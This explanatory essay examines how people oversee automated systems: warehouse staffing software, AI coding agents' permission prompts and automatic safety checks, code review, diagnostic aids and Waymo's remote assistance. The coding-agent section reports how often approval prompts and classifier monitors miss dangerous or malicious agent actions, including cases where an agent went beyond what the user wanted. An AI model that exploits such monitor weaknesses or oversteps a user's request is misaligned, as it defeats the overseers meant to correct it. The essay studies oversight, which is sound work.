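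The veterans' caution may be reasonable for them even if it is bad for the company. They will get the blame if they apply a fix suggested by the tool and it shuts down the payroll system, whereas an extra hour spent finding their own solution may go unnoticed. Telling them how accurate the tool is wouldn't change this, but an agreement about who is responsible when its advice causes a problem might.

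Even people who accept an algorithm's advice may not work any faster. The University of Michigan's *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?* describes a study by Clare Snyder, Samantha Keppler and Stephen Leider, in which about 400 participants were reluctant to use algorithmic recommendations to make quick decisions. How quickly they acted depended on their workload and how much they trusted the algorithm. A company may therefore set its targets too high if it assumes staff will accept each recommendation immediately.

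However, workers don't necessarily object to taking instructions from software. UCLA Anderson Review describes a field experiment in a retail distribution warehouse in which productivity was 17.9% higher on average when workers believed that an algorithm had set their workload. They also saw this as fairer, perhaps because they suspected a human manager of favouritism. The experiment concerned who assigned the work, and workers might like an algorithm less if they couldn't complete the work it assigned.

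### Should the company enforce the software's decisions?

Amazon has been testing software that decides how many warehouse workers to put on each job. According to IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider investigation, some warehouse managers kept ignoring the recommendations and asked engineers to turn the automation off. Some sites assigned more staff than the software allowed and edited time records to hide the extra hours. Amazon concluded in internal documents that good recommendations were not enough without enforcement, and made enforcement a goal for 2026. The company expected the systems to save hundreds of millions of dollars a year once fully in use.

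The managers' complaints resemble those of the packers and the baker. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* reports that the software moved workers away from areas that urgently needed them. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* adds that it overreacted to brief drops in package numbers by recommending staff cuts. One manager asked whether it understood that a tall, heavy worker would be far better at a physical job than a small 67-year-old. The manager may have information the software lacks, but this is also a judgement based on age and size. Records of each person's performance in the job would be a fairer guide, and the software could use them too.

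Amazon disputed the story's premise. It said it was running a small pilot in a few US warehouses, that managers still made the final decisions, and that the story relied partly on an early planning document.

The internal documents also argued that Amazon couldn't measure the software's accuracy without enforcing its decisions. This is partly right, because if the software assigns 20 people to a job and the manager uses 25, the results don't show how 20 would have done. But if Amazon enforced every recommendation, it would never learn when the managers were right. It could avoid both problems by enforcing the recommendations on randomly chosen shifts and letting managers override them on the rest, much as the pricing experiment blocked some proposals and let others through. The results might show, as they did for car parts, that managers should be able to overrule the software on only some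 decisions.

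## Coding agents: people who approve what an AI proposes

Programmers who use AI coding agents tend to approve almost everything the agents propose, whereas managers in Amazon's warehouses kept overruling the software that assigned their staff. A coding agent is a language model that can use a programmer's files and tools. The programmer describes a task, such as fixing a fault in a payments page, and the agent reads the code, edits it, runs commands and tests the result, sometimes in hundreds of steps.

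### Permission prompts and pull requests

People can check an agent's work at two stages. The first is during the work, when the agent stops to ask permission for an action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the company's agent, Claude Code, asked by default before it ran commands or changed files. OpenAI's agent, Codex, works in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the internet. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, Codex asks when it needs to do something outside the sandbox, and the user can approve that one action or every action of that type for the rest of the session.

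The second stage comes when the agent has finished and submits its changes as a pull request, a proposal to add them to the shared code. Someone on the team reads the changes, may ask for corrections, and approves or rejects them. Permission prompts mainly guard against damage while the agent is working, such as a deleted database, whereas pull request reviews guard against bad code.

### Almost every prompt gets a yes

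Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August. The company takes this as a sign that many users approve prompts without reading them.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people approve carelessly, because a careful reader would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative count of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 would have interrupted the user. An automatic reviewer rejected only seven of the 720. If it judged them all correctly, a perfect human reviewer would have approved 99% of the 720.

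To test whether people read approval prompts, Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers work on coding tasks without knowing which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which the software never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while an automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after they had answered 50 or more prompts.

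The automatic check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and the testers blocked six that the check had allowed. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone, if people had behaved the same way with the check in place.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less at stake than real users. Anthropic also designed the test and sells the product that did well in it. Its data on real use also favour the automatic check. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own settings and may have used them for different kinds of work.

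Even allowing for this, asking for approval every time looks like a poor use of people's attention. If people caught 13.6% of the seven actions that OpenAI's reviewer rejected, they would stop about one, and they would be interrupted 720 times to do it. Someone who has approved hundreds of harmless commands has the same reason to stop reading each request as a nurse with alert fatigue has to ignore alerts.

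Claude Code's users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those the agent presents for approval. One likely reason is that users judge a plan by what they want, which they know better than the agent does. For a permission prompt, they often have to judge whether a technical command is safe, and they may know less about that than the agent. Plans are also rarer than permission prompts, and a larger share of them may be wrong.

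### From asking every time to asking selectively

Both companies have moved most approvals from people to software. In Anthropic's version, called auto mode, actions that only read or search files go ahead without a check. Edits inside the project folder do too, because people can inspect and undo them through the project's version history. Other actions, such as running commands or changing files elsewhere, go to a second AI model, which blocks those it classifies as dangerous. After a block, Claude usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

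Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026, and Anthropic began extending it to most of its other Claude apps in late October. OpenAI had released a similar option for Codex in April. Of 10,000 actions OpenAI counted, 720 required leaving the sandbox, and the automatic reviewer approved 713 of those. Codex found a safer alternative to four of the seven rejected actions and stopped for the user on the other three. Trębacz and colleagues report that stops fell by a factor of roughly 200.

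This is routing, but with nearly all the cases automated. The person who used to decide 720 cases now decides three. Those three are more likely to need thought, so people may read them more carefully, but neither company has reported testing whether they do.

The automatic check also makes mistakes that a careful person might not. In Anthropic's tests, an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The company said that for someone who checks every action carefully, switching to the automatic check was arguably a step backwards. Apollo Research, a safety company, later tested the check with deliberately malicious actions. The check missed 12% of these before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterwards.

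Users had started to move away from approving every step before the defaults changed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for new users. Across all experience levels, the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions).

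So the experienced users were still paying attention, but they had gone from approving each action in advance to watching the work and stepping in, much like a fraud analyst who reviews payments that a model has already accepted. The figures don't show how many mistakes these users failed to interrupt.

### Bainbridge's irony and the worn-down overseer

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in her 1983 article *Ironies of Automation*. When engineers automate an industrial process, they usually leave a person to watch it and take over if it fails. But an operator who rarely runs the process by hand gets out of practice and loses track of what it is doing. As the automation improves, the operator steps in less often and is less prepared for the cases that remain, which are also harder.

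Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the same thing is happening to people who supervise AI agents. Their phrase for it is "oversight degrades the overseer". They describe several ways in which it could happen:

- An agent produces plans, commands and code faster than anyone can read them, and constant requests for approval tire the reader.
- Reviewers take shortcuts. Experienced programmers may assume that an agent will do what its plan describes, or that code is correct because it has passed its tests.
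- Someone who lets an agent do the programming gets less practice at programming, which is the skill they need to spot its mistakes. A beginner may never acquire it.
- Developers may use people's approvals to train later agents. If tired people approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training will produce more of it.

These would work at very different speeds. Anthropic's test with planted commands fits the first, since the testers did worse within a single session, and a break might be enough to restore their attention. The testers who answered the most prompts may also have been the hastiest, which would explain part of the decline. Loss of skill would take much longer, and a break wouldn't cure it. Much of the evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite for it comes from other kinds of work or from people's own accounts, so it can't show how quickly programmers lose the ability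 to find faults. They treat the training problem as a possibility that developers should guard against.

Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise during the work. Experienced Claude Code users give the objection some support, because they seem to have found a less tiring way to supervise. But interruption rates measure only how these users supervise, not whether they have kept the skill to recognise bad code.

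Another objection is that better explanations from agents will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues accept that these would help, but point out that a person still needs attention and expertise to evaluate an explanation, which may be wrong.

### Recruiters with better and worse tools

People may approve bad advice because they think checking is not worth the effort, or because they check but fail to see that the advice is bad. Dell'Acqua's experiment with recruiters, which Collins re-examined, is relevant to the first explanation, and a trial with doctors is relevant to the second.

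Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, starts from a model of a worker who can accept a tool's advice or make the effort to check it. Say that a right decision is worth 1 to the worker and that checking costs C. In the model, checking always reveals the right answer, so it leaves the worker with 1 − C. Accepting the advice leaves the worker with p, the chance that it is right. The worker therefore checks only if

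p < 1 − C.

Suppose C is 0.1 and a tool is equally reliable on every case. If it is right 85% of the time, the worker always checks and every decision is correct. If it is right 95% of the time, the worker never checks and 5% of decisions are wrong. The better tool leads to worse decisions, even though the worker behaves sensibly.

To test this, Dell'Acqua gave recruiters job applications built from an international survey of adult skills that included a maths test. They had to pick the applicants whose maths ability was above a threshold, so the test scores supplied the right answers. He randomly assigned them to work alone or with one of three tools, and told them how accurate their tool was. After 12 practice applications with feedback, they judged 32 that counted:

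| Tool | Tool alone is right | Recruiters are right | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 20 seconds |
| Weaker | 75% | 75.4% | 30 seconds |
| Better | 85% | 74.4% | 19 seconds |
| Near-perfect | over 99% | 84.8% | 19 seconds |

Recruiters with the weaker tool did slightly better than those with the better one, as the model predicts for some tools, but the one-point difference could easily be chance. On a second measure, which also accounted for the recruiters' confidence, the difference was borderline statistically significant (p of about 0.05).

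The difference in time is clearer, but the paper's title is a little misleading. Recruiters with the better tool spent about as long on each application as those with no tool. The weaker tool made recruiters spend 50% longer, perhaps because they no longer trusted it and went back to the application. Collins points out that the instructions differed in wording as well as in the accuracy figure. For example, the better tool was described as having made "a few mistakes" and the weaker one "some mistakes", so it isn't clear what the recruiters were reacting to.

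Dell'Acqua concludes that a firm may get better decisions from a less accurate tool that keeps its recruiters alert, but the figures support Collins's objection that the firm would do even better without the recruiters. With the better tool, recruiters overturned about 11 more right recommendations than wrong ones in every 100. With the weaker tool, they spent an extra ten seconds per application and only matched the tool's accuracy. In the model, effort always leads to the right answer, but real recruiters working alone were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Keeping recruiters alert therefore has little value unless they have information that the tool lacks.

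The objection is weaker outside a simple prediction task. These recruiters had to ignore everything except maths ability, and they couldn't interview anyone. Dell'Acqua also knew that the tool was right 85% of the time because he had the test scores. An employer has no such scores for the applicants it rejects, and a tool that was 85% accurate last year may be worse this year. Someone has to watch for a drop in accuracy, whether or not the law also requires a person to make the decision, but the person approving each application may not be well placed to notice one.

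### Doctors with a tool that got steadily worse

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether people notice when a tool deteriorates. They asked 48 participants to classify 40 heart sound recordings as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. They call all the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students.

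The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, but it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block they did worse than the AI alone. Later they did better than the failing AI, so they were rejecting some of its mistakes. But they still did worse than people working without it. Afterwards, six of the 48 participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed the decline.

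Half the participants had to give their own verdict before they saw the AI's. Researchers call this cognitive forcing, and it is a common proposal for preventing automation bias, because someone who has already reached a view should find it easier to reject bad advice. It didn't help in this trial. This group was right 52% of the time in the last block, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With 24 people in each group, that gap could be due to chance, so the trial doesn't show that judging first does harm.

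The participants' first verdicts suggest why it failed. These stayed about as accurate throughout, so the participants had not become worse at judging heart sounds. But their confidence in those verdicts fell sooner than their trust in the AI. As the AI disagreed with them more often, they seem to have concluded that they were the ones getting worse. The claim of 96% accuracy may have encouraged this. Schlicker and colleagues present this explanation as tentative.

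A small calculation shows how hard the early decline was to see. Suppose a doctor is right on 80% of recordings and makes mistakes unrelated to the AI's. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the two disagree on 26% of recordings, because one of them is right and the other wrong:

0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26.

If the AI's accuracy drops to 60%, the doctor and the AI disagree on 44% of recordings. Over ten recordings, disagreements rise from about three to about four, which nobody could distinguish from chance. Over 1,000 recordings, they rise from 260 to 440, which is unmistakable. A hospital could therefore detect the failure by pooling its doctors' disagreements, even if no single doctor could detect it.

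This can't excuse the participants' performance in the last block, in which the same doctor would disagree with the AI about eight times in ten. They had enough evidence by then, and most still didn't recognise it. Real failures are usually less abrupt, and doctors normally have more than a recording to go on, so the trial can't show how often this would happen in a clinic.

The recruiters overruled a good tool too often, while the doctors deferred to a bad one. General advice to trust AI more, or to trust it less, would therefore help one group and harm the other.

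### Twice the code to review

Reviewing a pull request takes more thought than answering a permission prompt, and agents have greatly increased the number of pull requests that need review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed 239 people who review code, and 77.8% reported an increase since AI-written pull requests became common in their projects.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a target in June 2025. Within a year, AI was to double the number of pull requests completed per engineer. The company got there after ten months:

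| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

AI accounts for only part of the doubling. The researchers' main estimate, which allows for changes that affected the whole company, is that AI raised a developer's output by 46%. The typical pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers hadn't just split their work into smaller pieces.

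The number of pull requests roughly tripled as the company grew, but the number of reviewers rose by only half, so each had about twice as many to review. The typical reviewer handled the extra load by approving about twice as many pull requests without comment as before, while still commenting on about three a month.

Yet the share of changes that developers later had to reverse stayed flat, and so did the rate of later fixes. This is good evidence that the company's greater speed didn't cause a surge in obvious failures. Much of the human review may have added little, or the AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch. But reversals are a crude measure, because a team is less likely to reverse a change that makes the code harder to understand or leaves an undiscovered security hole than one that breaks something. He and colleagues also note that reviewing helps programmers learn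 about each other's code. A team that stops reading its code may notice the harm only when it has to repair something that no one understands, as Bainbridge's argument would predict.

Human review has declined at more than one company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with such traces. That gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the data by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. The rate was lowest, below 30%, among those the paper calls fleet operators, presumably people who run many agents at once. Their rate had been about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use.

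### Why more code brought few extra releases

If people have to approve, test and launch the code that agents write, writing it faster should speed up the whole process only a little. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found this pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Tools that complete a line of code raised commits, the individual changes that developers save, by 40%. Adding agents that converse with the developer brought the total increase to 140%, and adding agents that work by themselves brought it to 180%.

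Developers with AI produced more, but the increase shrank at each later stage. MIT Sloan reports that they started 50% more projects and made 30% more releases. More new apps appeared in the main app stores, but people didn't use apps more in total.

Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by weak links, stages that still depend on people and hold up the rest. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25. This number measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, the two are like left and right shoes, and more of one is useless without the other. A standard formula for output with an elasticity of 0.25 is

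output = [½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³]^(−1/3),

where A is the AI's contribution, H is the human one, and both start at 1 with equal weight. If A rises to 2.8, a 180% increase, and H stays the same, output rises by only 24%. Even with an unlimited amount of AI, it could rise by no more than 26%. The equal weights are only for illustration, but the formula shows why a company that wants more finished software may gain more from relieving its reviewers than from buying a faster agent.

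Review is only one of the human stages, and the study doesn't measure how much of the delay it causes. People also have to decide what to build and whether it is good enough to release. Another explanation for the flat use of apps is that people have limited time to use them.

### Where to spend human attention

The simplest remedy is to ask people for approval less often and choose the questions better. The testers' decline from 17% to 5% suggests that each unnecessary prompt makes the next necessary one less effective. Asking people to approve a plan, or a finished batch of related changes, also gives them a question where their judgement matters. However, whatever chooses the questions may be wrong, and if a second model wrongly approves an action, no person sees it.

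Making actions reversible reduces the harm from such errors, but only once someone notices them. Under the routing rule for card payments, a review is worthwhile only if it prevents more loss than it costs. Suppose a prompt costs 50 cents of a programmer's time, and wrongly deleting a file costs $500 if the file is gone for good and $1 if the programmer can restore it. If the reviewer never errs, a prompt is worthwhile when the chance of a mistake is above 0.1% for the permanent deletion and above 50% for the reversible one. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If that is roughly right, people could review nearly all the irreversible actions and still see fewer than one in 100 of the agents' actions.

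Automatic tests can catch some of the errors a reviewer would otherwise have to notice. A test can check that a payment page still adds up the total correctly, and it works as well on the thousandth change as on the first. But it checks only what someone thought to test. If the same agent writes both the code and the test, a misunderstanding of the task may appear in both, and the code will pass. A reviewer who treats that result as independent evidence will be too confident in the code. It would be safer for a person to write or check the most important tests, which is less work than reading all the code.

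None of these shows whether the remaining human reviews are any good. To find out, a company can plant known errors in the work and count how many its reviewers catch, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend. Responding to the heart-sound trial in *A human in the loop is not a control*, Neely (2026) proposes a similar test and adds that companies should set limits in advance at which the machine has to defer. Anthropic's experiment shows how informative such a test can be, because the planted commands revealed whether those testers were careful, which a 97% approval rate could not.

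Planted errors also take up reviewers' time, and the company must make sure that none reaches customers. A reviewer who catches 10 out of 20 might have a true detection rate anywhere from about 30% to 70%, so a small test is better for judging a team than for ranking its members. Mitchell and colleagues warn that planting errors is also a form of workplace surveillance, and that staff may learn to look for the planted errors instead of the real ones. They suggest responding to a missed error with a break, a change of task or more training. They also suggest that people regularly do the work without AI to preserve their skill, but this is slower, and a company with a target for pull requests may be reluctant to allow it.

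Anthropic still recommends that people personally review Claude's high-stakes changes to live systems. Given how Anthropic's own testers performed, this review will protect a company only if the reviewer understands the system, has time to read the change, and hasn't just approved many others.

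## Driverless taxis: remote staff who answer the car's questions

A coding agent can usually wait for approval without harming anyone, but a driverless taxi may block a junction while it waits for an answer. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. Software drives them, and in an unclear situation it can send a question to a person in a distant office. This is a form of routing, so it depends on the software detecting when it needs help and on someone being available to answer correctly.

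### Advice, remote driving and safety drivers

Waymo explained the procedure in a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026). The car's software sends a request to a pool of remote staff, and an available agent trained in that type of question takes it. Some questions are simple, such as whether the car is clean. For harder ones, the agent may suggest a path around an obstacle. The software keeps control of the car throughout and can reject the suggestion. In one example, a car waited to follow a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it. Waymo adds that the software resolves the vast majority of its requests before a person answers.

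In remote driving, by contrast, a person steers and brakes from a distance, so even a short delay in the connection can cause a crash. Tesla's remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Waymo says it has never used remote driving. Its closest equivalent is a tool for prompting a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph, which it had used only in training as of February 2026.

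A safety driver sits in the car, watches the road all the time and takes over when the software makes a mistake. Waymo's remote agents don't watch any car between requests, so nobody is there to correct the software if it makes a mistake without asking for help.

In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Philip Koopman (2026), an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, rejects the distinction between advice and driving. He argues that all robotaxis have remote drivers and that the question is whether the car and its remote staff are acceptably safe together. Calling the staff drivers hides the fact that only the software can brake in time to avoid a collision, but Koopman is right that safety depends on the combination.

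### Seventy people for 3,000 cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars. About half the agents work in the United States and half in the Philippines. A signal typically takes 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and a US office, and 250 milliseconds if the office is abroad. Waymo's letter puts the average time from question to answer at "a matter of seconds".

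The fleet has grown since then. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that a November recall covered 4,488 cars, which appears to be the whole fleet. If the number of agents had stayed at 70, each would now serve about 64 cars.

Outsiders can't tell how much the cars rely on this help, because all seven companies that Senator Markey's office questioned refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. Waymo told him that requests per mile have fallen, and that the raw number means little because the software resolves most requests itself. Waymo could address this by publishing both the number of requests and the number that a person answered.

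The staffing figures set only a loose upper limit on how often agents answered the cars' questions. If each answer took 30 seconds, 70 agents could give at most 8,400 an hour. Waymo's cars were driving about four million miles a week, or about 24,000 an hour, so the agents could have answered a question about every three miles, though the true rate may be far lower.

### The safety record

Waymo's crash record is some of the strongest evidence for automation in any of these cases. By the company's analysis, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo also claims a 95% reduction in serious crashes.

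Waymo counts crashes in which anyone reported an injury, whoever was at fault, and divides the total by the miles its cars drove with nobody at the wheel. For comparison, it estimates the same rate for human drivers from police crash reports and traffic data for the areas where it operates. People don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo raises the human figure to account for unreported crashes.

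The human rate is therefore an estimate, made by a method Waymo chose. It is also an average that includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a sober, attentive driver in a new car would presumably come closer to Waymo's record. Still, only a very large adjustment would account for a gap of 82%.

The figures can't show whether the cars cause fewer deaths. The US has about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so about three would be expected over 270 million miles, and chance alone could easily produce one or five. The record is also better evidence about city streets than freeways, because Waymo only began offering freeway rides to the public in 2025. Crash rates also leave out other harm, such as a stopped car delaying an ambulance.

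### The San Francisco power cut

A fire at an electricity substation on 20 December 2025 cut off power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but that sometimes the software also requested confirmation from a remote agent that it was safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it had few cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

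This time, many cars reached traffic lights that were out at once. By Waymo's account, its cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions without working lights that day, but their requests for confirmation formed a backlog, and some cars waited so long that they added to the congestion.

The city's account focuses more on the cars that didn't move. The county transport authority, SFCTA, reports that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. The Voice of San Francisco reports almost 1,600 stoppages, so the count may include some cars more than once. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. One car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026) reports that the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive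 at 5:46 p.m. about a car blocking a fire engine.

The two accounts are compatible. Most crossings may have gone smoothly, but a few hundred badly placed cars are enough to obstruct a city whose traffic lights are out.

City dispatchers, who could have told Waymo which cars to move first, also had to wait on the phone. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that they called the company's hotline for emergency services 31 times. According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold.

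Waymo suspended its service during the evening, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. Incident reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after the time Waymo gives for the suspension, so stopping new rides did not quickly clear the cars from the streets.

Afterwards, Waymo began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions with less hesitation. It also said it was revising the confirmation checks to suit a larger fleet and promised to improve its emergency procedures. City supervisors questioned the company at a hearing in March 2026 and were not convinced that its promises went far enough.

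### How a small rise in questions stops a fleet

An example with invented numbers shows why a backlog can appear suddenly. Suppose 2,000 cars each ask one question an hour, and each answer takes 30 seconds. That makes 60,000 seconds of work an hour, enough to keep about 17 people busy. If the questions arrive independently of one another, 25 people are plenty. By the standard queueing formula, only about 4% of the questions would have to wait.

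Then the power fails, and each car still moving sends four questions an hour. The fleet now sends 8,000 questions an hour, but 25 people can answer only 3,000, so the backlog grows by about 5,000 an hour, or 83 a minute.

It can't keep growing at that rate, because a car that is standing still while it waits doesn't reach any new junctions. If W cars are waiting, the backlog levels off when the remaining cars ask exactly as many questions as the staff can answer:

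4 × (2,000 − W) = 3,000, so W = 1,250.

| Minutes after the power fails | Cars waiting (approximate) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 350 |
| 15 | 790 |
| 30 | 1,080 |
| 60 | 1,230 |

More than 60% of the fleet ends up stopped, and each car waits about 25 minutes for an answer that takes 30 seconds to give. Even if every moving car went back to sending one question an hour as soon as the power returned, the staff would need about 50 minutes to clear the queue.

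The company would need at least 67 people to keep up with 8,000 questions an hour, and on an ordinary day 50 of them would have nothing to do. It would be cheaper to have one person establish that a district has lost power and let the software apply that fact to every car there, so that the cars don't ask the same question thousands of times. Waymo's update on power cuts takes a similar approach.

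The cars could also request confirmation less often when the queue is long, as a fraud team reviews fewer payments when it is busy, because a 25-minute wait in a junction is very disruptive. But a car that crosses without confirmation will sometimes be wrong, and a mistake is dangerous at a dark junction full of impatient drivers. A company would have to test its software on such junctions before a power cut, rather than deciding during one that the cars can manage alone.

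Averages are a poor guide to staffing because a power cut, flood or earthquake gives many cars the same problem at once. The cars can also get in one another's way. A resident told Fortune (2025) that five Waymos were crowding a single junction. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that staff may need to free certain cars before others can move, which is hard if the system handles each car separately. An agent who answers questions in the order they arrive may clear a car that is stuck behind another stalled car.

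### A wrong answer about a school bus

Remote staff can give wrong answers even when there are enough of them. In Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and asked a remote agent whether the bus had active signals. US drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its stop arms out. According to the NTSB, the federal accident investigator, the agent answered "No" and the car drove past while the arms were still extended. Nobody was hurt.

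Waymo's software can reject bad advice when it conflicts with something the software has detected, such as the cyclist in the company's example. But here the software's question concerned the one thing it could not determine with confidence, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer.

Markey's office cites the incident as a reason to doubt the companies' assurances about unsafe advice, and asks whether the agent held a US driving licence. The NTSB says the agent was in Michigan, so the mistake is not evidence against Waymo's overseas staff. The scene may have been hard to judge, since five other vehicles passed the same bus.

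The software made similar mistakes without human help. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off while its lights were still on or its stop arm was still out. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the regulator is investigating whether Waymo's software update solved the problem, because most of the violations came after the update.

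### Closed freeways

In San Francisco, the cars asked too many questions. On freeways in 2026, Waymo's cars drove into roadworks that should have made them stop or turn away. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers the incidents in spring, and Rivers those in autumn:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Cars drive past ramp closure signs into roadworks in Phoenix six times |
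| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco |
| 25 June | Waymo starts to resume freeway driving with updated software |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes |
| 9 November | Another three |

On 6 November, a car also tried to get past police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways five days later. The state's motor vehicle department called them an "imminent hazard" to public safety, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips everywhere. It says the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

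According to the recall report, the software in the spring incidents either failed to recognise the roadworks or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. If the software doesn't recognise a closure, nothing prompts it to ask remote staff about it, so adding more staff would make no difference.

A car can also recognise a danger and still fail to respond safely. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a fault in which a car on a faster road might detect a flooded lane it could not cross and slow down without stopping.

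Getting help in time is harder at high speed. At 65 mph, a car travels about 145 metres in five seconds, so it may be among the cones before anyone has read its question. Stopping in a freeway lane to wait would also be dangerous. At a city junction, a car can wait with little risk of a high-speed collision, although waiting caused problems in San Francisco.

In June, Waymo gave remote staff a larger role in helping cars get out of construction zones, but the staff could not keep cars from entering them. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better. A simple rule to avoid a list of scheduled roadworks can keep a car away even if its software would fail to recognise the cones. The rule can't cover unannounced closures or police who decide on the spot to slow traffic.

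By the end of November, Waymo still had no permanent fix for closed lanes and kept its driverless cars off all freeways. This rule prevents safe freeway trips as well as dangerous ones, but it doesn't depend on the software detecting situations it can't handle.

### The safety driver in Tempe

Someone constantly watching the road could in principle have stopped a car from entering the roadworks. Uber relied on such a person when it tested self-driving cars in Arizona. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of its cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. It was the first known case of a self-driving test car killing a pedestrian.

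The NTSB found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified Herzberg at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier tracking data, so it failed to predict that Herzberg would cross the car's path. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving, leaving the safety driver as the main protection against a mistake.

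The driver was looking at a phone for most of the last few seconds before the crash and saw Herzberg too late. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. It named the driver's distraction as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little to counter the complacency that automation encourages. Several months earlier, Uber had cut the number of staff in each test car from two to one.

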